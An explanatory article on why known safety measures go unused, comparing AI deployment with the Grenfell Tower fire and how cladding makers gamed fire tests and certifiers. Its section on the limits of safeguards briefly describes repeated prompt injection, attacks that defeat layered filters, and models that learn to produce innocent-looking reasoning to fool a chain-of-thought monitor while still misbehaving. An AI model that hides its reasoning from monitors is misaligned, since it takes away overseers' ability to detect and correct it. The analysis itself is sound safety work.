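# Why known safety techniques fail to reach deployed AI systems: lessons from building safety

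## What it means for a safety technique to be known but unused

In July 2026 more than 100 contributors from 13 countries issued the second Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, a list of the research problems they consider most urgent for making AI safe. Stephen Casper of Harvard, Sören Mindermann of Cambridge and Oskar Galeev of the safety organisation Concordia AI led the writing, and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell sat on the steering committee. The contributors included government officials and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Most of the document concerns research that has yet to be done, but the contributors concede in the summary that many recent AI incidents "have been preventable with existing methods".

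Later, in the chapter on building AI systems, they say more cautiously that established methods would "likely" have prevented "some" incidents. These methods are better instructions to the model, further training, deliberate attempts to provoke failures (red-teaming) and monitoring. In the conclusion, they add that researchers had predicted some prominent incidents of the past year and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives alone were not enough to avoid them. These claims rest on the shared judgement of experts, not on a count of incidents. They also list how organisations come to leave safeguards out or apply too few of them as a topic for further research.

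A safety technique, or mitigation, is any measure that lowers the chance of a failure or the harm it does. In AI, the developer (the company that trains a model) may change its training or add a classifier, a second model that labels text or images and blocks harmful requests and answers. The deployer is the company or person that uses the model in a product or service. Construction has a much longer history of safety techniques that people knew about and did not use. Before fire climbed the outside of Grenfell Tower in London in 2017 and killed 72 people, manufacturers and officials already had test results showing how dangerously the type of cladding used on the tower could burn.

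### Four tests

After a disaster almost any missing safeguard looks obvious. To call a technique known but unused, four things need to be true of the moment when somebody decided about it:

1. There was evidence at the time that the technique worked against the danger in question.
2. It was available, at a cost that the people deciding could bear.
3. Those people knew about it.
4. The product that reached the public lacked it, or had it only in a weakened form.

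Suppose an owner refurbishes a block of flats without installing sprinklers, which would have added a few per cent to the cost of the work. Contractors sell sprinklers, and engineers have enough experience with them to know that they work. If the owner's fire consultant recommended them in writing, the omission passes all four tests. The verdict depends on each of these facts. An owner who never received the consultant's letter may have been careless, but did not knowingly leave anything out. An owner who turned down an untested mist device made a defensible choice. An owner who installed the pipes but connected them to a tank too small to feed them still fails the last test, even though the building nominally has sprinklers.

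The test of cost will cause most of the arguments, because the person who pays for a safeguard is often not the person it protects. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, describes this problem in AI. Many harms fall on third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images, and a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. A fairer measure of what is "bearable" therefore weighs the full burden of the technique, including delay and any loss of usefulness, against the harm to everybody affected. If the measure were the company's profits alone, hardly any omission would count.

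Whether a safety technique was known is harder to establish than it looks. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI products. Awareness of the risks has grown, and more companies use toolkits and guidelines. But staff still lack training and support from their organisations, and general-purpose tools often do not fit their products. Staff ignorance is therefore becoming a less convincing explanation for a missing safeguard, but the people with the power to hold back a release may not have known what their engineers knew. Most of the studies relied on interviews, so they record what staff said about their work, which may differ from what they did.

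### Five steps from discovery to use

Somebody has to discover a safety technique, choose it for a particular product, install it, check that it is there and works, and then maintain it. Different people carry out each step, both in tower blocks and in AI models.

| Step | Tower block | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered | Fire researchers and manufacturers develop and test a product. A certification body vouches to buyers that it has the properties claimed. | University researchers and developers' own research teams devise a method and publish results. |
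| Chosen | The owner and the designers write it into the plans. | The developer's managers and product teams decide which safeguards a release will have, in some companies under a safety framework, a published policy on risks and safeguards. |
| Installed | Contractors and subcontractors fit it. | Engineers train it into the model or build it around the model. Deployers add protections of their own. |
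| Checked | Building control officials check that the work complies with the regulations. An English high-rise project also has gateways, points it may not pass without the regulator's approval. | The developer runs evaluations, structured tests of what the model can do or tends to do. A release gate is a check that the model must pass before release. |
| Maintained | The owner looks after it. In an occupied English high-rise an accountable person has a legal duty to manage safety risks. | The developer and the deployers monitor the system in use and correct what goes wrong. |

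A technique can drop out at any point along this path, and the remedy depends on where. If a plumber shuts the sprinkler valve for a repair and forgets to reopen it, someone has to inspect the valve. More research into sprinklers or a stricter rule about what designers must specify will not help.

Building safety and AI safety differ most in who does the checking. Building control is, at least in principle, independent of the builder, whereas an AI developer usually runs its own pre-release checks on a product it wants to sell. Outside testers take part in some releases, but Bengio and colleagues found that most measures for managing AI risk were still voluntary in early 2026.

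Installing a safety technique is more complicated in AI than in a building, because many products consist of one company's model inside another company's software. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, participants say the firms that build such products are often the final link in turning safety advice into practice. Most closed models, which customers reach only through the developer's servers, come with some built-in protection, such as content filters. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the firm has to supply more of the protection itself. Even a closed model may come with less protection than customers assume. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer's own chatbot may have protections that are missing when another firm connects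 its software directly to the same model. Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how widely or how well those firms add their own protections.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) gives a small example of deployers knowing about a technique but rarely using it. The study covered staff in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for intruders. Nearly all the participants named retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, as a protection against invented answers and against relying too much on the AI, but only one reported using it. One participant also described colleagues who got around company policy by forwarding data to private email accounts so that they could put it into ChatGPT. The study leaves open whether retrieval-augmented generation would have worked in these teams,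 and the researchers call for field studies to find out which safeguards work in practice.

Finally, maintenance depends on information that arrives only after release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) groups this information into data on where companies have integrated a model and how much they use it, data on what people do with particular applications, and reports of incidents and wider effects. Both the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the guidance on generative AI from the US standards institute NIST call for this kind of monitoring. The developer tends to hold the usage data, while a deployer may be the first to hear about a problem, so neither can do all the monitoring alone.

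### When leaving a safeguard out is reasonable

Some of the same people have made a serious case against assuming that every unused technique is a scandal. Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, and Casper and Mindermann both worked on it. In an update to that report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) concluded that skilled attackers can get round current safeguards, that the safeguards' effectiveness varies between settings, and that their overall effect on harm remains uncertain.

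Attackers who had ten tries at prompt injection, which means feeding a model text designed to get past its safeguards, reportedly succeeded about half the time against major models released up to the middle of 2025. If each try had the same independent chance of success, a rate of about 7% per try would produce that result, since 0.93 multiplied by itself ten times is roughly 0.5. A safeguard that stops 93 attempts in 100 protects well against a careless user but much less well against somebody prepared to keep trying. Evidence that it works therefore has to address whichever of the two the developer is worried about.

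Developers try to make up for weak safeguards by stacking them, which is called defence in depth. Suppose three filters each miss one harmful request in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 8 harmful requests in 1,000, get past all three. But developers can't assume the mistakes are unrelated when someone is attacking the filters. The 2025 update cites research in which attacks designed to break each layer in turn defeated several layers together.

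Some techniques currently fail the tests. Researchers have proposed mathematical proofs that a model will meet certain safety conditions, but Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 report that such proofs do not scale to large models. A developer that ships a large model without one has therefore not left out an available safeguard. "Unlearning", a form of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, is available, but in open-weight models further training on fewer than 100 examples can undo it. A safeguard can also backfire. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor that text for signs of bad behaviour. If they then train the model on what the monitor finds, the model may learn to produce innocent-looking reasoning while continuing to behave badly.

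Safety techniques can also make a model less useful. Removing a model's knowledge of how to attack computer systems may weaken its ability to write ordinary code, which is much of what customers pay for. A government or company that acts early, on thin evidence, can also lock in a measure that does little.

These arguments do not cover every case. According to the 2026 report, content filters, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, are very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. A developer that leaves them out can object to the computing power they need or question whether they suit a particular use, but it cannot say there is no evidence that they help. The 2025 update also found that companies often apply safeguards inconsistently. Doubts about the science are unlikely to fully explain this, since every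 company has the same published evidence, although companies do sell different products and tolerate different amounts of risk.

### How little research covers AI in use

Better evidence on deployed systems would settle many of these disputes, but there is little of it. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading companies and six American universities, and classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research. They then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and risks after release, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and invented facts. The matching papers made up about 4% of the companies' generative AI research and 6% of the universities'. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, which are among the most common protections in real products.

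The method probably misses some relevant work. For medicine, the search used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would miss a paper about patients that contained none of the search terms. Companies also do research they never publish. But the true number of studies of AI in use would have to be many times the count before they made up a large part of the field.

A newer and larger count supports this. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 classified as safety research, 94% relied on automated measurements. These papers used evidence from human participants, deployed systems or audits less often than papers on AI ethics did. Part of this result comes from the categories, since each paper could go into only one and work on the robustness of deployed models had its own category outside safety.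 The count may therefore overstate the gap.

The shortage directly affects two of the four tests. Evidence that an AI safeguard works usually comes from a laboratory, so a company can reasonably doubt how much the safeguard would achieve in its product. The company can also use that doubt as an excuse, because it holds the records that could resolve it (what users asked, what the filters caught, what got through). Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a product has a safeguard at all. Strauss and colleagues propose giving accredited researchers access to such records, with legal protection for the companies that share them.

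## Grenfell Tower: how manufacturers passed fire tests with unsafe products

On 14 June 2017 a fire in a fourth-floor kitchen at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, spread to the outside of the building and killed 72 people. Contractors had recently refurbished the tower with insulation and an outer layer of aluminium composite panels. The public inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick, found in its first report that the panels were the main reason the flames spread so fast. *The testing and marketing of key products* (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024), written for the second report, uses company emails, test reports and witness evidence to reconstruct how such materials came to be on sale for tall buildings.

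Each panel had a 3 mm core of polyethylene, a common plastic, between two aluminium sheets 0.5 mm thick. In a fire, the polyethylene melts and burns. At a trade event in Oslo in 2007, a consultant named Fred-Roderick Pohl compared 5,000 square metres of such panels to a truck carrying 19,000 litres of oil. Pohl was working for another manufacturer and may have wanted to promote solid aluminium, but his comparison is about right. A 3 mm core over that area contains 15,000 litres of plastic, which holds slightly more energy per litre than oil. Gérard Sonntag, marketing manager of Arconic, which later supplied the Grenfell panels, was in the audience. He reported back that Pohl had asked who would be responsible if such a building burned and killed "60 to 70 persons".

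The foam insulation behind the panels also contributed to the fire. Most of it was RS5000, made by Celotex, and about 5% was K15, made by Kingspan. Kingspan did not know until after the fire that K15 had been used on the tower, but the company is relevant here because Celotex copied its methods.

### What Class 0 and BS 8414 measure

Class 0 was a British rating for the surfaces of building materials. Laboratories assessed it with two small-scale tests from the standard BS 476. The Part 6 test rated how much a material would add to a growing fire, and the Part 7 test measured how far flame spread across its surface. Approved Document B, the government's guidance on fire safety in buildings, accepted Class 0 panels on the outside of buildings over 18 metres tall. Inside Housing, a trade magazine, reports that many people thought Class 0 was too low a standard and that the government had received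 warnings to toughen it.

A panel with a dangerous core can do well in a fire test if its surface performs well. In 1997 an earlier Arconic panel with a polyethylene core tested well enough for Class 0. That rating could not show what would happen once a large fire had melted or bent the aluminium surface and reached the core.

BS 8414 is a much larger test. The laboratory builds a complete section of outer wall, including panels, cavity, insulation and fire barriers, and lights a fire at the bottom. Part 1 of the standard covers walls with a masonry backing and Part 2 covers steel frames. A separate document, BR 135, sets the pass criteria. The wall fails if sensors higher up record more than 600°C within a set time, and the laboratory stops the test if flames come over the top.

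A BS 8414 result applies only to the complete wall that was tested. An aluminium panel may melt and let fire into the cavity where a cement panel would keep it out, so a wall could pass with one panel and fail with the other, even if the insulation was the same. Approved Document B therefore let builders either use insulation of "limited combustibility", a category that excluded both K15 and RS5000, or build a wall that had passed BS 8414 as a whole. No combustible insulation board had general approval for tall buildings, but Kingspan sold K15, and Celotex sold RS5000, as if it did.

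### Arconic's two kinds of panel

Installers could rivet Arconic's Reynobond 55 PE panels flat to a frame or hang them on hidden rails as cassettes, which are shallow trays made by grooving and folding the sheet. Grenfell Tower had cassettes. The grooves expose more of the polyethylene core, the folded edges can trap the polyethylene as it melts, and the metal skins come away more easily because no rivets hold them.

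In December 2004 the French laboratory CSTB tested both forms under the European system, which grades materials from A1 at the top to F. The riveted panel appeared to reach Class B. CSTB stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the specimen was releasing more than 400 kilowatts of heat, so it could not classify the cassette. Claude Wehrle, a technical manager at Arconic, later said the company had treated this as a freak result from a single specimen. A freak result would have been a reason to repeat the test, but Arconic did not do so until 2011. CSTB had to stop the test early then, and again in 2013. The cassettes ended up in Class E.

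To sell in Britain, Arconic needed a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), whose approval designers trusted. Wehrle sent the BBA the riveted result and withheld the cassette result, although the contract required Arconic to disclose all its test data. In January 2008 the BBA certified both forms without distinguishing between them. The certificate also stated that the panels "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface". That statement was based on British tests of a different version of the panel, which had a fire-retardant core.

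Arconic's staff wrote to one another about the problem for years. In March 2010 Wehrle told colleagues that they had to keep the cassettes' failure to reach Class B "VERY CONFIDENTIAL". A year later, according to Inside Housing, he wrote that the company could "still work with national regulations who are not as restrictive". In February 2014 he told the sales staff that all Reynobond 55 PE was now Class E. That April the British sales representative sent the old BBA certificate, without comment, to Harley, the cladding contractor at Grenfell.

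The fire-retardant version comes close to meeting all four conditions for a known but unused safety technique. By 2003 its test results were good enough for Class 0, and in 2006 it reached European Class B. Arconic already sold it, at a higher price. Arconic's managers also knew about it. Sonntag had returned from Oslo recommending that they work out the cost of selling only that version, and in 2015 Wehrle wrote that everything should move to the fire-retardant core urgently, while calling this view "technical and anti-commercial". In 2016 Arconic told its French sales staff to offer only the fire-retardant version, but British customers still got polyethylene unless they asked for something else.

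These results don't show exactly how much the safer core would have slowed the fire at Grenfell. The 2006 test was on riveted panels, and Moore-Bick and colleagues found no sign that Arconic had tested fire-retardant cassettes by then. But Arconic could have paid for another test to find out how the cassettes performed.

### Kingspan's 2005 test

In May 2005 a wall containing Kingspan's K15 foam passed the BS 8414 fire test at the Building Research Establishment (BRE), Britain's best-known fire-testing laboratory. The wall had a masonry backing and outer panels of non-combustible cement-based board that nobody would fit to a real building. Kingspan had chosen these panels to represent non-combustible panels in general. Kingspan then told customers that K15 itself had passed and was acceptable above 18 metres.

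By September 2006 Kingspan was selling a different version of K15, with a new gas to expand the foam and small holes in the foil covering. The foil supplier had warned in 2005 that the holes could let gases from the heated foam escape and burn. Kingspan started selling the new version before it had finished testing it.

BRE stopped the next large test, in December 2007, early to avoid setting fire to the laboratory. Ivor Meredith, who ran Kingspan's test programme, called it a "raging inferno" in a report to senior managers. He wrote that the new foam had burned "on its own steam" and behaved very differently from the old. Three more walls failed in 2008. As managers argued in their defence, the failures alone did not prove that the foam was at fault, because other parts of those walls also differed from the 2005 wall. But when smaller tests compared the two foams directly in April 2008,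 the new one caught fire sooner and gave off about twice as much heat.

In June 2008 Kingspan's technical director, Malcolm Rochefort, wrote that "we can't carry on providing something that we know fails a fire test", but the company kept selling the product. Its managers did not seriously consider suspending sales or going back to the old foam, an obvious mitigation. They hoped to improve the new foam and used the 2005 test result in the meantime.

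Under pressure from customers and inspectors, Kingspan began testing again in 2014. Two walls failed. A third passed in July, but it contained a trial version of K15 that the company never sold. Kingspan used that result to market the ordinary product until October 2020.

### Celotex's second test wall

Celotex was losing sales to K15, a combustible foam, and could not understand how Kingspan had got it approved for tall buildings. It asked Jonathan Roper, a business graduate who had joined straight from university in 2012, to find out. Roper worked out that Kingspan was relying on customers' ignorance, and in November 2013 he told a manager that "realistically our product shouldn't be used behind most cladding panels" because it would burn.

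Roper's slides for a meeting that month listed estimated chances of passing BS 8414 with different outer panels. Ordinary aluminium composite panels with improved fire barriers had less than a 50% chance. Panels in European Class A2, which hardly burn, had 80%, and cement boards like Kingspan's had 90%. Celotex chose an A2 panel. In February 2014, flames came over the top of the wall after 26 minutes and it failed the test.

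The company passed the test on its second attempt, on 2 May. This time it used outer panels 12 mm thick instead of 8 mm. It also put 6 mm boards of magnesium oxide, which does not burn, next to the upper temperature sensors and at the top of the wall, and covered them with 8 mm panels to keep the surface nearly level.

A manufacturer can legitimately strengthen a wall until it passes if it then tells builders to copy the stronger wall, but Celotex hid the change. BRE's report did not list the magnesium oxide boards, although one photograph showed them. Celotex asked BRE to remove the photograph. BRE kept it in, but customers received a shortened report without photographs. The sales brochures carried a warning that the result applied only to the wall described, but a builder who followed the description exactly would still have left out the boards. According to Building Design, Roper admitted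 to the inquiry that this was a "fraud on the market".

The deception came out after the fire, when Celotex reviewed its own records. The company disclosed that the wall in the test differed from the one described in the report (Specification Online, *BRE withdraws test results for Celotex product*, 2018).

### Four ways to game a fire test

These cases involve four kinds of gaming, each of which needs a different check.

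| Kind of gaming | Example | Check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered test set-up | Celotex put non-combustible boards beside the temperature sensors. | Compare the finished test wall with the drawings, the parts delivered and the written report. |
| Superseded product | Kingspan used a 2005 result to sell a foam it had changed by 2006. | Match the exact version in the test to the version on sale, and ask again after every change. |
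| Selective disclosure | Arconic gave the BBA the riveted result and kept back the cassette result. | Get a full list of tests, including failed and abandoned ones, from the laboratory. |
| System result sold as a product result | Kingspan and Celotex advertised their boards as acceptable above 18 metres. | Compare the wall in the test with the wall the builder plans to put up. |

Selective disclosure is the hardest method to detect from outside, because every document the certifier receives may be genuine. Misuse of a system result is the easiest to detect, at least for someone who understands the test. Wintech, a façade engineering firm, began asking in 2006 why a test on masonry should apply to steel-framed buildings. In 2013 Kingspan promised Wintech test results for steel frames within six months, and Wintech replied that it would publicise its concerns if the results were late.

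Manufacturers also combined these methods. Wehrle admitted in a 2016 email that Arconic had got its Class B result for riveted panels by "arranging" the system to pass, so even the favourable result it chose to disclose was doubtful. Kingspan's July 2014 result came from a foam that was not yet on the market and never reached it. The check that catches results from superseded products would also catch this one.

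### How the claims got past BRE, the BBA and LABC

The Celotex wall stood in BRE's laboratory for 17 days after the test. The thinner panels were a different colour from the rest, so a red band showed where the extra boards were. Philip Clark, the BRE employee in charge, denied knowing about the boards. Moore-Bick and colleagues disbelieved him because of delivery notes, testimony from the people who designed and built the wall, and a recording from a camera on Clark's head in which he and Roper appear to discuss the boards. They concluded that Clark had left the boards out of the report to help Celotex, although they found no sign that he gained personally.

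Two colleagues reviewed the report and missed the discrepancy. One of them, Tony Baker, called this a "very basic error", according to Building's *BRE manager admits missing rigged Celotex fire test was 'very basic error'*. After the details became public in 2018, BRE declined to review its testing rules or its other results, Inside Housing reported.

The BBA assessed Reynobond from documents rather than by examining walls, and between its first assessment and the fire, nobody on its staff was an expert in how materials react to fire. It agreed to certify the panel as it left the factory, although nobody would use it in that form and the main European test could not accommodate it. When the certificate came up for review in 2013, BBA staff wrote to Arconic at least twelve times for up-to-date information without getting a proper answer. The contract allowed them to suspend the certificate,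 but in January 2015 they closed the review using publicly available material such as Arconic's own brochures. The Grenfell panels were ordered two months later.

The BBA copied Kingspan's proposed wording about the 2005 test verbatim into its 2008 certificate for K15. For buildings above 18 metres, the certificate referred readers to the certificate holder, Kingspan.

Local Authority Building Control (LABC), an organisation of council building inspectors, then also approved K15. It gave the work to David Jones, a surveyor in Herefordshire, a rural county with no buildings over 18 metres. Jones had no training in fire testing and said so, but LABC told him he could rely on the BBA certificate. In May 2009 LABC issued a certificate stating that K15 could "be considered as a material of limited combustibility". This claim was false, and it removed the main obstacle to using K15 on tall buildings.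 A Kingspan manager, Philip Heath, called the certificate "GOLD" and told staff to stop further fire tests on K15.

Jones also relied on accreditation. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) assesses whether certification bodies are competent, but does not retest the products they certify. LABC's manual treated certificates from UKAS-accredited bodies, such as the BBA, as likely to be sound. Accreditation therefore led others to trust the BBA for expertise it did not have.

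An inspector looking at K15 in 2010 could have found Kingspan's brochure, a BBA certificate and an LABC certificate that all supported its use. But the BBA had taken its key statements from Kingspan, and LABC had taken its evidence from the BBA and Kingspan. None of the three organisations had compared the foam on sale with the foam used in the 2005 test.

### When the manufacturer is the customer

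Manufacturers paid for the tests and certificates, supplied the evidence and commented on the drafts. The residents of the buildings were not customers of BRE, the BBA or LABC. A certifier that refused a certificate could lose a client straight away, while the harm from a wrongly issued certificate fell on other people, perhaps years later.

A senior BBA employee told the inquiry that the client decided what the BBA would assess, and that the BBA objected only if it had good reason. In 2014, LABC still had no test evidence for K15 on steel frames. Its scheme manager was then preparing a quotation to certify up to 30 other Kingspan products, and LABC extended the existing K15 certificate that autumn. Moore-Bick and colleagues concluded that BRE had grown too close to its clients over the years and had sacrificed scientific rigour to stay financially sustainable.

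Manufacturers' payments to certifiers do not fully explain the certifiers' mistakes, because paid certifiers sometimes said no to Kingspan. BRE refused to give K15 a general endorsement after the 2005 test. The BBA tightened its K15 certificate in December 2013 against Kingspan's wishes. In 2014 BRE refused to pass a failed K15 wall even when Kingspan said it was consulting lawyers, but BRE had a video of flames coming over the top of that wall. Refusing was probably harder when the question was about wording or missing information, and harder still for staff who did not understand fire tests. A certifier that took no money from manufacturers but knew as little about fire as the BBA did might have made many of the same mistakes.

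In September 2009, a director of Rockwool, which makes competing insulation, complained to LABC that K15 was not of limited combustibility. LABC replied in February 2010, dismissing the complaint because it came from a competitor. Rockwool did stand to gain, but it was also right, and LABC could have confirmed this by checking the definition in Approved Document B.

### The companies' replies

The trade magazine Building reports that Celotex has admitted "unacceptable conduct" in describing its product but maintains that this did not influence the decision to use RS5000 at Grenfell. This defence has some merit, because even the incomplete description specified fibre cement panels, so anyone who compared it with the plans for Grenfell could have seen that the walls were different. But Celotex sent its shortened report to Harley in August 2014, and its brochures presented RS5000 as suitable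 for tall buildings.

Kingspan withdrew its 2005 test and two from 2014 shortly before its witnesses appeared at the inquiry. SMART's *Kingspan and the Grenfell Tower Inquiry* (2021), a critical account from a trade union, quotes the company's admission that the products in those tests were "not sufficiently representative" of what it was selling. Rochefort told the inquiry that the long reliance on tests of the old foam was a mistake. Meredith admitted that the company had knowingly made false claims to increase sales. The emails supported Meredith's account, and Moore-Bick and colleagues accepted it.

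Arconic conceded less, arguing that the BBA certificate recorded only what the panels were capable of achieving, that the BBA was responsible for the statement about Class 0, and that CSTB had published the European classifications. Moore-Bick and colleagues found that the classifications were probably not on CSTB's website before late 2014, and saw no reason why a British buyer would have looked there. Wehrle declined to give evidence in person, citing a French law on disclosing information to foreign proceedings, so the inquiry had to judge his emails without hearing him explain them. But Claude Schmidt, Arconic's president, did testify, and agreed that the company had deliberately concealed the cassettes' true performance from the market.

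Arconic also argued that designers were responsible for checking that a cladding panel suited their building and complied with the regulations. The Inquiry accepted this up to a point, but designers could make those checks only if they had the test results, and Arconic had withheld them.

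## Grenfell Tower: how responsibility was divided and enforcement failed

Arconic's certificate was misleading, but the people who chose its panels for Grenfell Tower, included them in the plans, fitted them and inspected the work could each have asked how the cladding would behave in a fire. The government could have asked much earlier. In 2001 a laboratory working for it set fire to a test wall covered in the same general type of panel, and the wall failed within minutes.

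### Who was meant to check the cladding

The Building Regulations required the outside walls of any building to "adequately resist the spread of fire", given its height, use and position. Under Approved Document B, designers of tall buildings could either choose materials that each met the guidance, sometimes called the "linear route", or use a complete wall that had passed the BS 8414 fire test.

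The project did neither. The foam insulation was too combustible for the linear route, and the wall Celotex had tested used different panels. The fourth volume of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) records that most witnesses on the design thought the team had taken the linear route or did not know which route it took. These witnesses included people from the architect, the fire consultant, the main contractor and the cladding contractor.

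The client was the tenant management organisation (TMO), which ran the tower for the Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea. A client has to make sure that somebody it employs understands fire tests, even if it doesn't understand them itself. The TMO sought that advice from Exova, a fire engineering consultancy, which was to write one fire strategy for the existing tower and another for the refurbished one, but never finished the second. The TMO went ahead with the refurbishment without it, though it could have noticed that the final version had not arrived.

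Exova was probably the party best equipped to spot the danger. According to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week five*, all three of its drafts of the second strategy stated that the changes would have "no adverse effect" on external fire spread and promised to confirm this with an analysis in a later version. Exova argued that the TMO had asked it to consider only the conversion of the lower four floors. If so, it didn't need to give an opinion on the outside walls. A busy architect could easily have remembered the reassurance and forgotten that it still had to be confirmed.

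Exova's other work on the tower was also weak. The inquiry heard that Clare Barker, one of Exova's principal engineers, reviewed the report on the existing building and passed it as "fine" despite a series of gaps and assumptions (Inside Housing, *Fire engineer signed off Grenfell assessment as "fine"*). The firm could be much more critical in private, and in emails from summer 2012 it described the architect's plans as making "a crap condition worse" (Inside Housing, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recap*).

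Those plans came from the architect, Studio E, which had to produce a design that met the regulations, including in its choice of materials for the outside walls. The Inquiry found that Studio E failed to recognise how dangerous the panels were, and that Studio E, Rydon and Harley had each assumed somebody else was responsible for fire safety.

Rydon, the main contractor, had to appoint competent subcontractors and supervise them. According to Construction Management's *Grenfell Inquiry*, the Inquiry criticised Rydon for not knowing the regulations, failing to investigate whether Harley was competent, and relying too heavily on third parties and building control. Rydon also decided, without consulting the TMO, not to keep Exova on, although it was the only firm on the project whose whole job was fire safety.

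Rydon had a financial interest in the panels too. Its witness Simon Lawrence agreed that the company had probably kept part of the saving from using aluminium composite panels as extra profit, and said Rydon could have meant to hide the size of the saving from the TMO. This is evidence that Rydon misled its client about money, but not that anyone at Rydon knew the cheaper panels would burn.

Harley, the cladding contractor, was supposed to bring specialist knowledge. Arconic and Celotex had sent it misleading documents, but its staff knew something about how the panels would behave in a fire. Simpson's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 10* covers the week they gave evidence and takes its title from this remark: "As we all know, ACM will be gone rather quickly in a fire!" ACM stands for aluminium composite material. The remark may mean only that the thin metal would melt away, which is less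 alarming than a plastic core that feeds the flames. Still, a cladding specialist who expected the panels to disappear in a fire had good reason to ask what would happen next.

### What building control could have done

The council's building control department was the last check before the work began. The law required the applicant to submit full plans showing that the work would comply with the building regulations. The council then had five weeks, or up to two months by agreement, to pass the plans or reject them as defective. It could also order an owner to remove or alter work that broke the regulations. When the work was finished, it could issue a completion certificate, which counted as evidence of compliance but not as proof.

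These were strong powers, and the Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that the council should have used them to identify any mistakes in the design or materials, but it did not. Part of the difficulty was that the council relied on the applicant's plans for information, and Rydon relied on the council to find mistakes in those plans. The law also required the council to pass plans unless it found something wrong, so an inspector who overlooked a problem would approve it.

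The council also had to consult the London fire authority. But except on the riskiest or most complex projects, both sides expected the consultation to cover only escape routes and firefighter access, so a fire officer could answer all the council's usual questions without considering what the cladding was made of.

The refurbishment had many layers of checking on paper, but each party could treat the others as a reason to check less. An architect can reasonably rely on a fire consultant if the consultant does the work, but someone has to confirm that it has been done. Nobody on this project confirmed it for the outside walls. In a statement on its findings, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry said that the organisations that contributed to the disaster did so through incompetence in most cases, and through dishonesty and greed in some.

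The Grenfell team may not have been unusually bad. Building's *Failures in refurbishment job that led to fire 'likely widespread'* reports that the Inquiry thought similar failures were probably common across the industry. Stricter contracts at one tower would not have solved such a widespread problem, but the government could have changed the guidance that everyone used.

### Warnings from 1991 to 2000

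In April 1991, a fire spread up the full height of Knowsley Heights, a block of flats on Merseyside. The government had paid for the building's new cladding, which was made of glass-reinforced plastic with a Class 0 rating. According to the first volume of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, the department responsible for building regulations was told within days that its own press office wanted to "play down" the fire.

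BRE, a fire-testing laboratory then owned by the government, investigated the fire. Its staff probably thought Class 0 meant non-combustible, so they concentrated on the missing cavity barriers (strips that block the gap behind cladding) and did not discuss the burning panels. The department then drew mostly the wrong lesson from the fire when it revised Approved Document B in 1992. It strengthened the advice on barriers and required tall buildings to have Class 0 surfaces on both sides of the panel.

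Raymond Connolly, a scientist at BRE, supplied better evidence in 1994. He built ten full-scale cladding systems on a nine-metre test rig, eight of them with Class 0 plastic sheets. In one test the flames reached the top in 15 minutes. Connolly concluded that small-scale tests, including those used for the Class 0 rating, did not show how dangerous a complete wall could be. He did not call for a ban on combustible cladding, and nobody seems to have treated the problem as urgent. He expected BRE to develop a large-scale test and the department to make it compulsory for high-rise walls. BRE developed the test, which became BS 8414, but the department never made it compulsory.

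In June 1999 a fire at Garnock Court, a tower block in Irvine, Scotland, killed one resident and spread up the plastic cladding to the roof. BRE, by now a private organisation, tested samples of the panels for the local council. The samples burned so fiercely that they endangered the equipment, and BRE concluded that the panels had probably never met Class 0. But its report to the department on the same fire left out every mention of Class 0, as well as BRE's advice to the council to use non-combustible materials wherever possible. The Inquiry thought somebody had probably removed the references to Class 0 deliberately, but could not establish who or why.

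After the Garnock Court fire, a parliamentary select committee investigated the risks of external cladding. In December 1999 it reported that most existing cladding did not appear to pose a serious threat, but that the country should not wait for many people to die before taking reasonable precautions. It recommended that all external cladding either be entirely non-combustible or pass the large-scale test.

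The department put the large-scale test into its guidance in 2000 as an alternative to Class 0. A manufacturer whose panel would fail the large-scale test could therefore keep using Class 0, which was easier to meet. Officials had told the minister, Nick Raynsford, that none of the committee's recommendations was substantial. They mentioned the proposal to adopt the large-scale test but did not explain that the committee wanted cladding to be non-combustible unless it passed. Raynsford approved a reply saying that the department's own review had found nothing to suggest the existing guidance was unsafe.

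### The test of 2001

The department did pay for more research. BRE sent 45 questionnaires to building owners and companies, asking about their cladding. WS Atkins, an engineering firm, replied that flames generally spread rapidly on composite aluminium panels with combustible cores. There is no evidence that anyone asked the firm for details.

BRE then ran a series of tests in 2001 and 2002 on 11 products that their manufacturers sold as Class 0. Only four achieved the rating. One of the four was an aluminium panel with a polyethylene core, the same basic design as the panels later used at Grenfell. When BRE tested it on a full-size wall, the temperature outside the wall passed the limit within three minutes. After five minutes the flames were 20 metres high, about twice the height of the rig. Staff put out the fire and stopped the test within six minutes.

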